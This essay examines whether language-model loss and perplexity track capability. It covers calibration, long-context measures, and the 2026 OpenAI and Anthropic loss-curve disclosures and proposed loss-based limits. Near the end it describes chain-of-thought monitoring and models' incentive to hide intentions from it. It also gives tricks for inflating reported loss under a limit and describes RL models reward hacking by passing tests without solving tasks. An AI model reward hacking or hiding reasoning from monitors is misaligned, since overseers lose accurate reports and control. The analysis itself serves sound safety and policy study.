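Someone could reply that a model that has learned who wrote *Carmen* and uses this to predict a new biography is generalising in an ordinary sense. The biography is new, the fact is true, and a user may well ask about it. A model cannot deduce an arbitrary birth date from other facts, so one that memorised no facts would be worse at predicting text and less useful.

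Theory supports this reply. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) divide what a model retains into reusable rules, facts that no rule implies, and leftover information about which examples were in the training data. Only the last is useless for predicting new text. They also prove a limit for facts that follow no pattern, when true claims are rare among the plausible ones. If a model's scores carry b bits of information per fact and it accepts every true claim, it must also accept at least a share 2⁻ᵇ of the false ones. That share is a quarter at 2 bits per fact and about one in a thousand at 10 bits. Learning better rules cannot lower this limit, and rules and facts compete for the same capacity. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise treats memorising exceptions as necessary for good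 performance.

The reply is right about facts and common phrases that will occur again. Predicting them in new documents counts as in-distribution generalisation by definition, however the model does it. But a model that can do this may not be able to combine facts in new ways, which people often have in mind when they take low loss as a sign of intelligence. The theoretical case for low loss relied on both abilities, while the kNN-LM experiments improved recall and left recombination roughly unchanged.

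If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, the loss on that token is 0.15 bits, whether the model recalled the token or worked it out. Comparing the loss on old and new documents can reveal memorisation of particular texts, but not how much of the remaining success comes from recall, because the new documents contain many of the same names, phrases and facts. To find that out, a tester has to look at tokens that no stored phrase or fact could supply, such as the total in a newly invented sum.

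## What does an average over tokens hide?

A model's loss is an average of logarithms, and both the logarithm and the averaging can mislead. The logarithm combines how often the model is right with the confidence of its predictions, so a more accurate model can have a higher loss. A serious failure on the few tokens that matter for a task can also leave the loss almost unchanged, because those tokens are averaged with the many that don't matter.

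### Confidence and accuracy

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, isolated the effect of the logarithm by considering a test in which every question has two possible answers. The model picks the correct answer on a share a of the questions. It always gives the answer it picks the same probability, c, which is its confidence. When it is wrong, the correct answer had only the remaining probability, 1 − c, so

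loss = −a ln(c) − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

Suppose a model choosing between two answers is right 90% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.999. Its loss is almost zero when it is right and 6.9 nats when it is wrong, which averages to 0.692. Another model is right only 80% of the time but gives its choice a probability of 0.8, and its average loss is 0.500. The less accurate model therefore has the better score. The more accurate one barely beats a model that always gives each answer a probability of 50%, which has a loss of 0.693.

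Solving the formula for a gives the accuracy that a model needs at each level of confidence to reach a given loss:

a = [loss + ln(1 − c)] / [ln(1 − c) − ln(c)]

Plotting this accuracy against confidence gives an equal-perplexity curve. The table lists points on the curve that passes through the model with 80% accuracy and a confidence of 0.8.

| Confidence | Accuracy needed for a loss of 0.500 |
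|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80.0% |
| 0.9 | 82.0% |
| 0.99 | 89.3% |
| 0.999 | 92.8% |
| 0.9999 | 94.6% |

Any model below the curve has a loss above 0.500, even if it is more accurate than the 80% model. As confidence approaches 1, the accuracy needed for a loss of 0.500 approaches 100%, because an error made with complete confidence has an infinite loss.

A curve can also slope downwards. A model with 90% accuracy and a confidence of 0.6 has a loss of 0.551. If its confidence rose to 0.8, its accuracy could fall to 76% without raising the loss. Veličković and colleagues call such cases an unjustified free lunch, because a model with low confidence can improve its perplexity by becoming more confident while getting more answers wrong.

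### Confidence on longer strings

Real models are more confident in some answers than others, so these curves cannot show how often selecting by loss gives the wrong model in practice. To find out, Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The rule is simple, but it is hard for transformers to apply to strings longer than those they were trained on.

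The researchers trained the model on strings of up to 16 bits for 5,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They then tested each checkpoint on new strings of the same lengths and on strings of 128 bits. On the familiar lengths, the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have worked well. On the 128-bit strings, checkpoints with higher loss tended to be more accurate. The most accurate checkpoint on these strings had one of the highest losses and was also one of the most confident.

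The difference comes from how confidence and accuracy changed during training. On familiar lengths they rose together, so the growing confidence was justified. On longer strings, later checkpoints could be just as confident but less often correct, and each confident error added heavily to the loss. The experiment covers one training run on an artificial task, so it does not show how common such reversals are in large language models. It does show that a strong relation between loss and accuracy on familiar material can reverse on the unfamiliar material that matters most for measuring generalisation.

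### The case for penalising false confidence

These examples look like faults in the logarithm only if accuracy is all that matters. In the two-choice test, a model with accuracy a has the lowest loss when its confidence c equals a. A model that is right 90% of the time would have a loss of 0.325 at a confidence of 0.9, far below the 0.500 of the 80% model. If both models are well calibrated, the more accurate one always has the lower loss. The 90% model did badly because its confidence implied an error rate of one in a thousand, when its actual error rate was one in ten.

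In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The logarithmic score is strictly proper because any departure from the true probabilities adds a positive Kullback–Leibler divergence to the expected loss.

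Many simpler scores fail this test. Suppose a tester averaged the probabilities given to the correct answers, without taking logarithms. A forecaster who believed that one of two answers was 80% likely would expect to score 0.68 by saying so (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but 0.80 by claiming to be certain, so this score would encourage false confidence. Accuracy ignores confidence, so it gives forecasters no reason either to exaggerate theirs or to report it honestly.

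Whether calibration matters depends on how people use the answers. Someone who checks only the answers that a model gives a probability below 99% would accept every answer from the overconfident model, and 10% of them would be wrong. The same person would check every answer from the 80% model. For someone who always takes the most probable answer and ignores its probability, the overconfident model is better because 90% of its answers are right.

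Honest probabilities also matter more in ordinary text, where several next words may be reasonable, than in parity, where only one answer is correct.

But strictly proper scores differ in how heavily they penalise false confidence. The quadratic score is also strictly proper. For two possible answers, one version squares the difference between 1 and the probability given to the correct answer, then averages over the questions, so lower is better. The 90% model scores 0.100 and the 80% model scores 0.160, which puts the more accurate model first. All strictly proper scores rank the true probabilities best, but they can rank two imperfect forecasts differently. Gneiting and Raftery therefore suggest choosing a proper score to suit the problem. The logarithm suits compression, where a confident error requires many extra bits, but this does not make it the right measure of how often a model answers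 correctly.

A tester can often separate the two qualities by recalibrating the model. Raising the temperature, a setting that spreads out a model's probabilities, to about 3.14 would lower the overconfident model's confidence from 0.999 to 0.9. This would reduce its loss from 0.692 to 0.325 without changing any of its answers. But finding the right temperature requires questions with known answers from the same distribution, and these may be unavailable when the material is new.

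### A wrong copy with almost no loss

The confidence problem would remain even in a test with a single question. Veličković and colleagues also proved a result that depends on averaging over many tokens. In the task they studied, the model reads a string of bits followed by a stop symbol and must then write out the same string. For example, after 01010 and the stop symbol, it should write 01010.

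The proof relies on a property called continuity, which Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, established for a large class of transformers. For any small change ε in the output probabilities, there is a share δ of the prompt such that altering less than that share changes each probability by at most ε. The last token must stay the same, and δ depends on the model but not on the length of the prompt. The argument then runs as follows:

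1. Take a string that the model copies correctly and confidently at every length, such as a row of zeros.
2. Cut the string off after N bits and flip one of them. This changes no more than 1/N of the prompt, which is less than δ once N is large enough.
3. By continuity, the model's probabilities hardly change. It clearly preferred the original bit at every step before, so it still does.
4. The model therefore writes out the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong.
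5. The wrong bit has a high loss, but the other N − 1 bits cost almost the same as before. Dividing by N makes the effect of the error as small as one likes.

Suppose the model gives every original bit a probability of 0.999, including at the flipped position. The loss on the original string is 0.0010 nats per bit. The loss on the altered string is 0.0079 if the string has 1,000 bits and 0.0011 if it has 100,000, although the copy is wrong in both cases.

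If a model correctly and confidently copies one string at every length, there must be long strings that it copies wrongly with nearly the same loss. If it is completely confident on the original, the loss on the wrong copies approaches zero. These errors also have little effect on training, because training averages over tokens too.

In their proof, Veličković and colleagues let the model read its own output, whereas loss is normally measured by feeding in the true text. With the true text, the flipped bit might also disturb the prediction of the next bit, but the average would hide two errors as easily as one.

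### How far the theorem reaches

The result applies to decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. It also requires compact position embeddings, meaning that the numbers that encode each token's position stay within fixed limits however long the text becomes. Most common methods, including RoPE, meet this condition. The proof also assumes that the model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero and always outputs the most probable token.

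If the model instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it needs much higher confidence to copy even the original string. A model that gives each correct bit a probability of 0.999 would copy 1,000 bits without an error only 37% of the time. A model confident enough to copy the original reliably will still probably fail on the altered string, if the string is long enough for continuity to apply.

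Veličković and colleagues checked the prediction on a small transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits and on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters. They compared a row of 0s with the same row ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, both models kept giving the 0s a high probability, but the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed. The losses on the two strings moved closer together. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes tried to end its answer too early.

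Pasten and colleagues tested continuity more directly. They gave several language models a row of 190 zeros and 100 copies of it, each with one digit changed, and asked for the next digit. None of the models changed its prediction for any of the copies. When more digits were changed, those near the end of the row affected the predictions most, and those near the beginning had little effect. The models became more sensitive when the researchers made the attention mechanism adjust to the length of the text, so a different design may reduce this insensitivity.

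The theorem establishes that misleading strings exist, but not how long they must be for a particular model or how often people write anything like them. Ordinary prose is rarely one token away from a long text that a model can reproduce with near certainty. A closer case might be a standard contract in which someone has changed one figure. If a model predicted the standard figure, the error would barely affect the average loss over the contract, although the changed figure could be the only token that matters to the reader. None of these experiments included such documents.

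### Long documents

According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), perplexity predicts performance much less well on tasks with long inputs than on tasks with short ones. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* suggests this is because perplexity may mostly reflect how well a model uses nearby words. Yet developers have often cited low perplexity on long texts as evidence that a model can use a long context window.

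*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with LongEval, a benchmark in which a model must find a particular line in a long list and report the number on it. Most of the expected answer is a set phrase that repeats the question, and only the number requires the model to look back through the list. The researchers measured perplexity separately on the number and on the rest of the answer, using two models and prompts of 2,000 to 28,000 tokens.

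| Model | Prompt length | Correct answers | Perplexity of the number | Perplexity of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 2,000 tokens | 100% | 1.49 | 2.15 |
| Yi-6B | 28,000 tokens | 48% | 2.08 | 2.24 |
| CLEX-7B | 2,000 tokens | 82% | 1.31 | 2.22 |
| CLEX-7B | 28,000 tokens | 24% | 2.59 | 2.24 |

Both models did much worse with the longest prompt, but their perplexity on the set phrase hardly changed. An average over the whole answer would therefore hide much of the decline.

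### Finding the tokens that need distant context

Ordinary documents do not come with the important tokens marked. Fang and colleagues' solution, LongPPL, uses a second model with strong long-context abilities to find them:

1. The reference model predicts each token twice, once with the full context and once with only about the last 4,000 tokens.
2. The tester keeps a token if the full context raises the logarithm of its probability by more than 2, which means multiplying the probability by at least 7.4.
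3. The tester drops any token whose probability is still below about 13.5% with the full context, since such tokens are hard to predict in any case.
4. LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the remaining tokens, calculated with the full context.

A token counts if the full context raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.6, but not if the context raises it from 0.001 to 0.05, even though the second increase is larger in relative terms. When Fang and colleagues applied a similar rule to LongEval, it separated the numbers from the other tokens with up to 98.2% accuracy.

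They then calculated ordinary perplexity and LongPPL for nine models on 50 government reports, and compared both with the models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. LongBench includes answering questions about documents and summarising text, and RULER consists of artificial tasks such as finding hidden items. A useful measure should have a correlation near −1 with the benchmark scores.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
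|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL, with Qwen2-72B as the reference | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| LongPPL, with Llama-3.1-8B as the reference | −0.96 | −0.89 | −0.90 |

Fewer than 10% of the tokens in the reports passed even the test of a large gain from distant context, so ordinary perplexity mostly measured how well models predicted tokens that distant context did not help much. Repetition alone does not explain LongPPL's success. When Fang and colleagues instead calculated perplexity on phrases that had already appeared in the document, the correlations were only −0.41, −0.10 and −0.05.

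The comparison probably exaggerates how badly ordinary perplexity does, because the nine models come from several families with different tokenizers, and perplexity per token is not comparable across tokenizers. The LongEval results do not have this problem, because they compare each model only with itself. The sample is also small. With nine models, if the usual assumptions hold, an observed correlation of −0.84 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to −0.97.

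The rankings also depend on the reference model. With Qwen2-72B as the reference, Mistral-7B had the third-best LongPPL and Qwen2-7B the sixth. With Mistral Large 2, Qwen2-7B came second and Mistral-7B sixth. Letting each model choose its own tokens did not work. The scores were then nearly the same for every model, since a model that selects only tokens it already predicts well will always seem to do well on them.

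In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) later used LongPPL to monitor a model with 1.22 billion parameters during about 100 billion tokens of extra training on long texts. LongPPL fell predictably and RULER scores generally rose. Comparing checkpoints of one model avoids the problem of different tokenizers, but both measures could have improved simply because the model trained for longer.

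LongPPL is also unsuited to short texts. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found that it was often unstable on documents with fewer than ten selected tokens. In a comparison of short written reasoning strategies, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) found correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

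Distant context can also help models predict the other tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the context usually lowered the loss on more than 40% of tokens. More context therefore makes many tokens slightly easier to predict and a few much easier. LongPPL measures only those few, and it still uses the logarithmic score. The long-context problem is therefore mainly about which tokens are averaged, and choosing different tokens would not fix false confidence.

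### Smooth curves made of separate steps

Averaging can also hide when a model learns something. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found that the loss on an individual token usually stays roughly level during training, drops over a limited period, and then levels off again. The average loss falls along a smooth curve, which might suggest that the model is improving steadily on every token.

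Many such drops can average out to a smooth curve that no single token follows. Suppose a test has 100 tokens, and the loss on each one falls suddenly from 3 nats to 1 at some point in training. If 40 tokens drop in the first period, then 20, 13, 10 and 8 in the next four, the average loss goes from 3.0 to 2.20, 1.80, 1.54, 1.34 and 1.18.

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. They recorded the loss on each token of a fixed test set at many checkpoints and fitted an S-shaped curve to each record:

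token loss at time t ≈ final loss + drop × [1 − σ(s × (t − τ))]

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), τ is the midpoint of the drop, which they call the token's learning time, and s is its steepness. In the examples they compared, the drop for a given token came at a similar time in training runs with different random starting points. This suggests the timing depends more on the token and its context than on chance.

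Many tokens were learned early, and fewer and fewer were learned later. To test whether this pattern explains the average curve, the researchers assumed that every token's loss curve dropped with the same shape, but at that token's own learning time. Adding up these drops closely reproduced the rate at which the average loss fell.

They repeated the analysis, varying the amount of data and the model size instead of training time. One set of 50 runs used between 1 billion and 35 billion tokens. Another set of 60 runs used models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters. The same account fitted both sets, as well as a much smaller model with different training data and tokenizers.

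The evidence that tokens improve at different times is stronger than the evidence that each improves suddenly. An S-shaped curve can also describe a gradual decline, and fitting the same kind of curve to every token makes the drops look more alike. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real token losses are noisy and sometimes rise, and they use the curve to locate the main drop rather than to describe the losses exactly.

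The learning times were still useful for choosing training data. When the researchers increased the share of training samples whose tokens were due to be learned in the next stage, test loss fell about 11% faster.

The differences in timing help explain how abilities can appear at particular loss thresholds while the average loss falls smoothly. The order of learning also somewhat supports the idea that later reductions in loss reflect harder skills. Finzi and colleagues had suggested, as a useful story, that learning progresses from grammar to complex patterns, and Wang and colleagues measured something similar. On average, tokens from books, papers and general web pages were learned earliest, followed by mathematics and factual material, and then by worked reasoning, question answering and code. Tokens that depended on longer contexts were also learned later, but so were rare tokens, so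 late learning does not always indicate reasoning.

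## Can base-model loss track the progress of frontier AI?

The weaknesses of loss as a score began to matter in practice on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. In the accompanying essay, Pachocki argued that developers should use such figures to help decide when to hold back. Twelve days later, Anthropic published a curve of its own base models' losses and argued against basing a limit on loss alone.

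### OpenAI's case for shared limits

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, lists the main levels and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them:

| Model | Loss | New abilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Useful chains of thought |
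| Recent models | below 0.8 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | Breakthroughs on open problems in mathematics |

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Perplexity falls from about 2.7 to 2.1 across the table.

Pachocki argues that benchmarks soon stop being useful because models approach full marks, while perplexity has remained a consistent measure for years and has reliably signalled new abilities. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, he writes, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks AI research could see something similar from 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring can keep up. He expects more field-changing abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know which ones, and suspects that nobody may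 be testing for them yet.

He therefore proposes "common limits". Developers would agree on a level, based on loss and other measurements, and not exceed it until their ability to understand and monitor models reached a specified milestone. They would then move to the next limit.

Pachocki's earlier essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026), helps explain why he wants to limit pretraining in particular. It describes chain-of-thought monitoring, which OpenAI relies on to check how its models behave. OpenAI rewards the results of a model's reasoning but tries not to train the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions from a monitor that reads it. But better pretraining also makes models much smarter when they write no reasoning, which leaves the monitor with less to read. Loss could therefore serve as a rough gauge of the abilities that this safeguard does not cover.

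Pachocki concedes several weaknesses. Each company measures loss on its own data, and nobody can tell from the loss what a model can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Chain-of-thought reasoning also greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss if that minimum is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30.

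### Did progress speed up in 2026?

The loss of OpenAI's models started falling much faster in 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to data from 13 models, excluding an unreleased one. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

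The difference between the two rates matters for Pachocki's proposal. OpenAI's unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. OpenAI would reach the range of 0.68 to 0.70 within two and a half to four months at the newer pace, but would need about one and a half to two and a half years at the older one.

Some of the bend may come from the way OpenAI measured loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase that largely welcomes the disclosure, Zvi Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. The small test set is less of a problem because every model is scored on the same files, so an unusually easy file helps them all. But a few files that happen to resemble the newer models' training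 data could still distort the trend.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the curve may not correct for this. Longer tokens raise the loss per token. If the new tokens were 10% longer on this code, GPT-4o's reported loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.82 in GPT-4's tokens, and the curve would hide a real improvement in 2024. With that corrected, the pace in 2026 would be roughly three times the earlier pace instead of seven. The tokenizer change could therefore exaggerate the bend, but it could not have caused the fall in loss in 2026.

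Even if the fall is real, AI research may not have become permanently faster. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up. The bend comes at about the same time as a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research all coming together. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied its accumulated improvements, and used computing power it had not previously been able to exploit. Loss would then fall quickly until OpenAI had used up this backlog, and more slowly after that. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim it is established, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

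Anthropic's curve fits that explanation fairly well. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, gives a loss of 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. Going by these end points, loss fell by about 0.025 a year up to Mythos Preview and 0.043 a year after it. The rate less than doubled, while OpenAI's rose about sevenfold. METR also finds that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's. It attributes part of the difference to Anthropic's loss having kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

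### What post-training adds at the same loss

OpenAI's curve barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the company's models improved greatly, mostly through post-training. Raschka is nevertheless fascinated by how well the curve still correlates with how good the models seem in practice.

To put a number on it, Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. In a simple version,

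expected score = 1 / (1 + exp[−s × (C − D)])

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. If s is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty scores 73%, and one 20 points above it scores 88%. Two models can therefore get comparable ratings without having taken the same tests, as long as enough other models link the tests together. *Epoch AI*, an online reference page, says that Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

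These are Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, as reported in Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and by 机器之心:

| Model | Base-model loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and they score far above GPT-4o with practically the same loss. GPT-4.5, which was mainly a larger pretrained model, had a lower loss than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher, while o3 scored 22 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also improved without a clear drop in loss, scoring 130, 132.9 and 140.5 with losses of about 0.279.

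Base-model loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it cannot reflect the gains from that training, and measuring loss again afterwards would not capture them either. Loss measures how well a model predicts text that someone else wrote, while a reasoning model can write many tokens of its own before it commits to an answer. Suppose a model must multiply two large numbers and gives the right product a probability of only 2% when it answers at once. If it can split the problem into 12 steps and gets each one right 98% of the time, it will reach the right answer about 78% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to choose such steps, and more computing at answer time lets it check them or try again, without the model having to predict ordinary text any better.

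This may also explain why no capability index shows a bend in 2026 matching the one in OpenAI's loss. As Techkoll reports, METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how efficiently they use additional output tokens, and that using them more efficiently can raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes. Both Epoch's and METR's indexes let models use output tokens flexibly. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis in a research note that has had less review than its usual reports.

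The timing of earlier changes is consistent with this explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, nostalgebraist notes that the best scores on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around when reasoning models were introduced. Most of that change came from OpenAI, whose loss was nearly flat at the time. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic had made the same shift to large-scale training in reasoning, but later. If so, OpenAI's scores could have risen at a steady rate while the main source of improvement changed from reasoning to pretraining.

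### How fast do models improve at a fixed loss?

Kaplan's examples involve few models, and his index rests mostly on private tests. Ivanov ran a broader test on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (30 November 2026). The test included every reasoning model that had a public score on Epoch's index and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the machine Ivanov used. The 19 models tested were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

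The method had four steps:

1. Collect web text, code and miscellaneous material, with three datasets of each kind, all written after the models' training data ended.
2. Measure each base model's loss on this text and adjust for its tokenizer.
3. Fit a straight-line formula that predicts the finished model's index score from its base model's loss and its release date.
4. Compare the effect of release date with the rate at which the best open-weight models improved over the same era.

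The formula has the form

index score ≈ a − b × loss + c × release date

with a, b and c fitted to the data. It accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The value of c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. So if two models had base models with equal loss but came out a year apart, the newer one would score about 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing one rate by the other gives 52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

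The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on code instead of web text or miscellaneous material. Ord had also criticised OpenAI's curve on the grounds that recent models train more on code and so would improve faster on a test made of code. Ivanov concludes that this doesn't matter much. This only partly answers the criticism of OpenAI's curve, because the sample included no OpenAI models and OpenAI's test consists of one company's internal code.

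Because c covers everything that changed over time without lowering the loss on these texts, the 52% may include progress that didn't come from post-training. For example, developers may have chosen pretraining data that helped with benchmarks more than with general prediction. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the choice of data can considerably shift the relation between loss and task performance. The estimate also varied more when Ivanov made larger changes to the method, such as using models from only one company, although 52% always stayed within the margin of error.

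Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading private models, especially if their loss were capped. Companies would then have to rely on post-training and inference-time compute, and would probably invest more in both. Past data can't show how fast models would improve under those conditions.

### Loss as a forecast

Kaplan does not dispute that loss is an excellent research tool. A company can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and it can keep the test text, tokenizer and much of the training method the same from one model to the next. Anthropic's figures for its models since June 2026, as 机器之心 reports them, show how close the relation can be:

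| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The correlation between loss and score is −0.95, and a straight line fitted to the data typically misses by nearly 2 index points. That would be accurate enough to predict that the latest internal model would clearly beat Fable 5.2, but not to rank models that are close together. Opus 5.5, for example, had a higher loss than the August internal model but outscored it. Post-training presumably improved over these months too, so lower loss may not explain all of the improvement in scores. This hardly matters to a research team that mainly wants to know whether the next model will be much stronger, unless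 the team changes its post-training method and still relies on the old line.

### Loss as a public indicator

Outsiders have a harder time using loss to track progress. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's test, while Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's. The losses differ so much because each company uses its own data and units, and Kaplan says only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. The two models score 176.4 and 179.4 on Anthropic's index, but that comparison is not quite fair either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

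Even the shapes require care, because the same reduction in avoidable loss looks larger in percentage terms on a text with lower entropy.

A published loss curve is still more informative than training compute, which several laws rely on. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define frontier models. Anthropic disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to Kaplan, better algorithms have contributed so much that loss now reflects a model's capability far better than total training compute does. A regulator who watched only compute would have missed much of this progress, part of which would have been visible in the loss.

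Loss is therefore a reasonably good public indicator of pretraining trends at one company, provided the company keeps its test fixed and discloses any change of tokenizer. It does not show which company is ahead, and a flat curve is not evidence that progress has stopped. Anyone relying on OpenAI's curve in 2024 and 2025 would have missed the rise of reasoning models.

### Loss as a binding limit

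A limit, unlike a forecast, has to give some assurance that a model on the permitted side is not too capable. Kaplan argues that loss cannot do this, because it tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A model with very low loss is probably capable, unless the test text has leaked into its training data, but a model with higher loss may be weak or may be capable because of much better post-training. If developers had agreed never to go below 0.89 on OpenAI's scale, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

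Ivanov estimates that such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, but does not consider this a decisive objection, since halving the speed is better than doing nothing and might even be the right amount. However, the estimate assumes that developers report their losses honestly and keep training their models in much the same way, and a limit would give them reasons to misreport losses and change how they train.

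#### Making the loss look worse

A developer can raise a model's loss without making it less useful. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to every token containing it. The model's perplexity is therefore infinite on any text with a Z, yet it could be arbitrarily capable.

A subtler trick would move a tenth of the model's probability at every step to tokens that never occur. Every real token would then keep 90% of its probability, which raises the loss by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 nats per token. On OpenAI's scale, this would raise the loss from 0.732 to 0.837, an increase equal to about eight months of progress at the 2026 rate. Deleting the unused tokens afterwards would restore the original model exactly.

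An auditor who could inspect the model would probably catch this. Kaplan is more concerned about ordinary decisions that would not look like cheating. As 机器之心 recounts, a developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, when loss often drops. It could add other training objectives, or use text diffusion, which does not train a model by ordinary next-token prediction. It could also leave the test data in a format that no longer matches the training data. Each of these choices could make the loss look worse without weakening the model after reinforcement learning.

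This objection depends mainly on developers' incentives. Customers do not pay for low pretraining loss, so a higher loss does the developer almost no harm. To get a worse score on a broad capability index, the developer would have to either sell a worse product or lie about it, and auditors would be more likely to detect the lie. Loss has been informative so far partly because developers had strong reasons to minimise it.

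#### A shift towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller, cheaper base models with much more reinforcement learning. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the later stage, after the official measurement.

He thinks this could be more dangerous than better pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model is trained in environments, which are tasks with a way of scoring the result. If a programming task rewards any code that passes a few tests, a model may learn to produce the expected outputs without solving the problem. Anthropic runs thousands of environments, and training hard on even one with a faulty reward can strengthen bad behaviour. The company has linked some recent alignment incidents to flawed environments.

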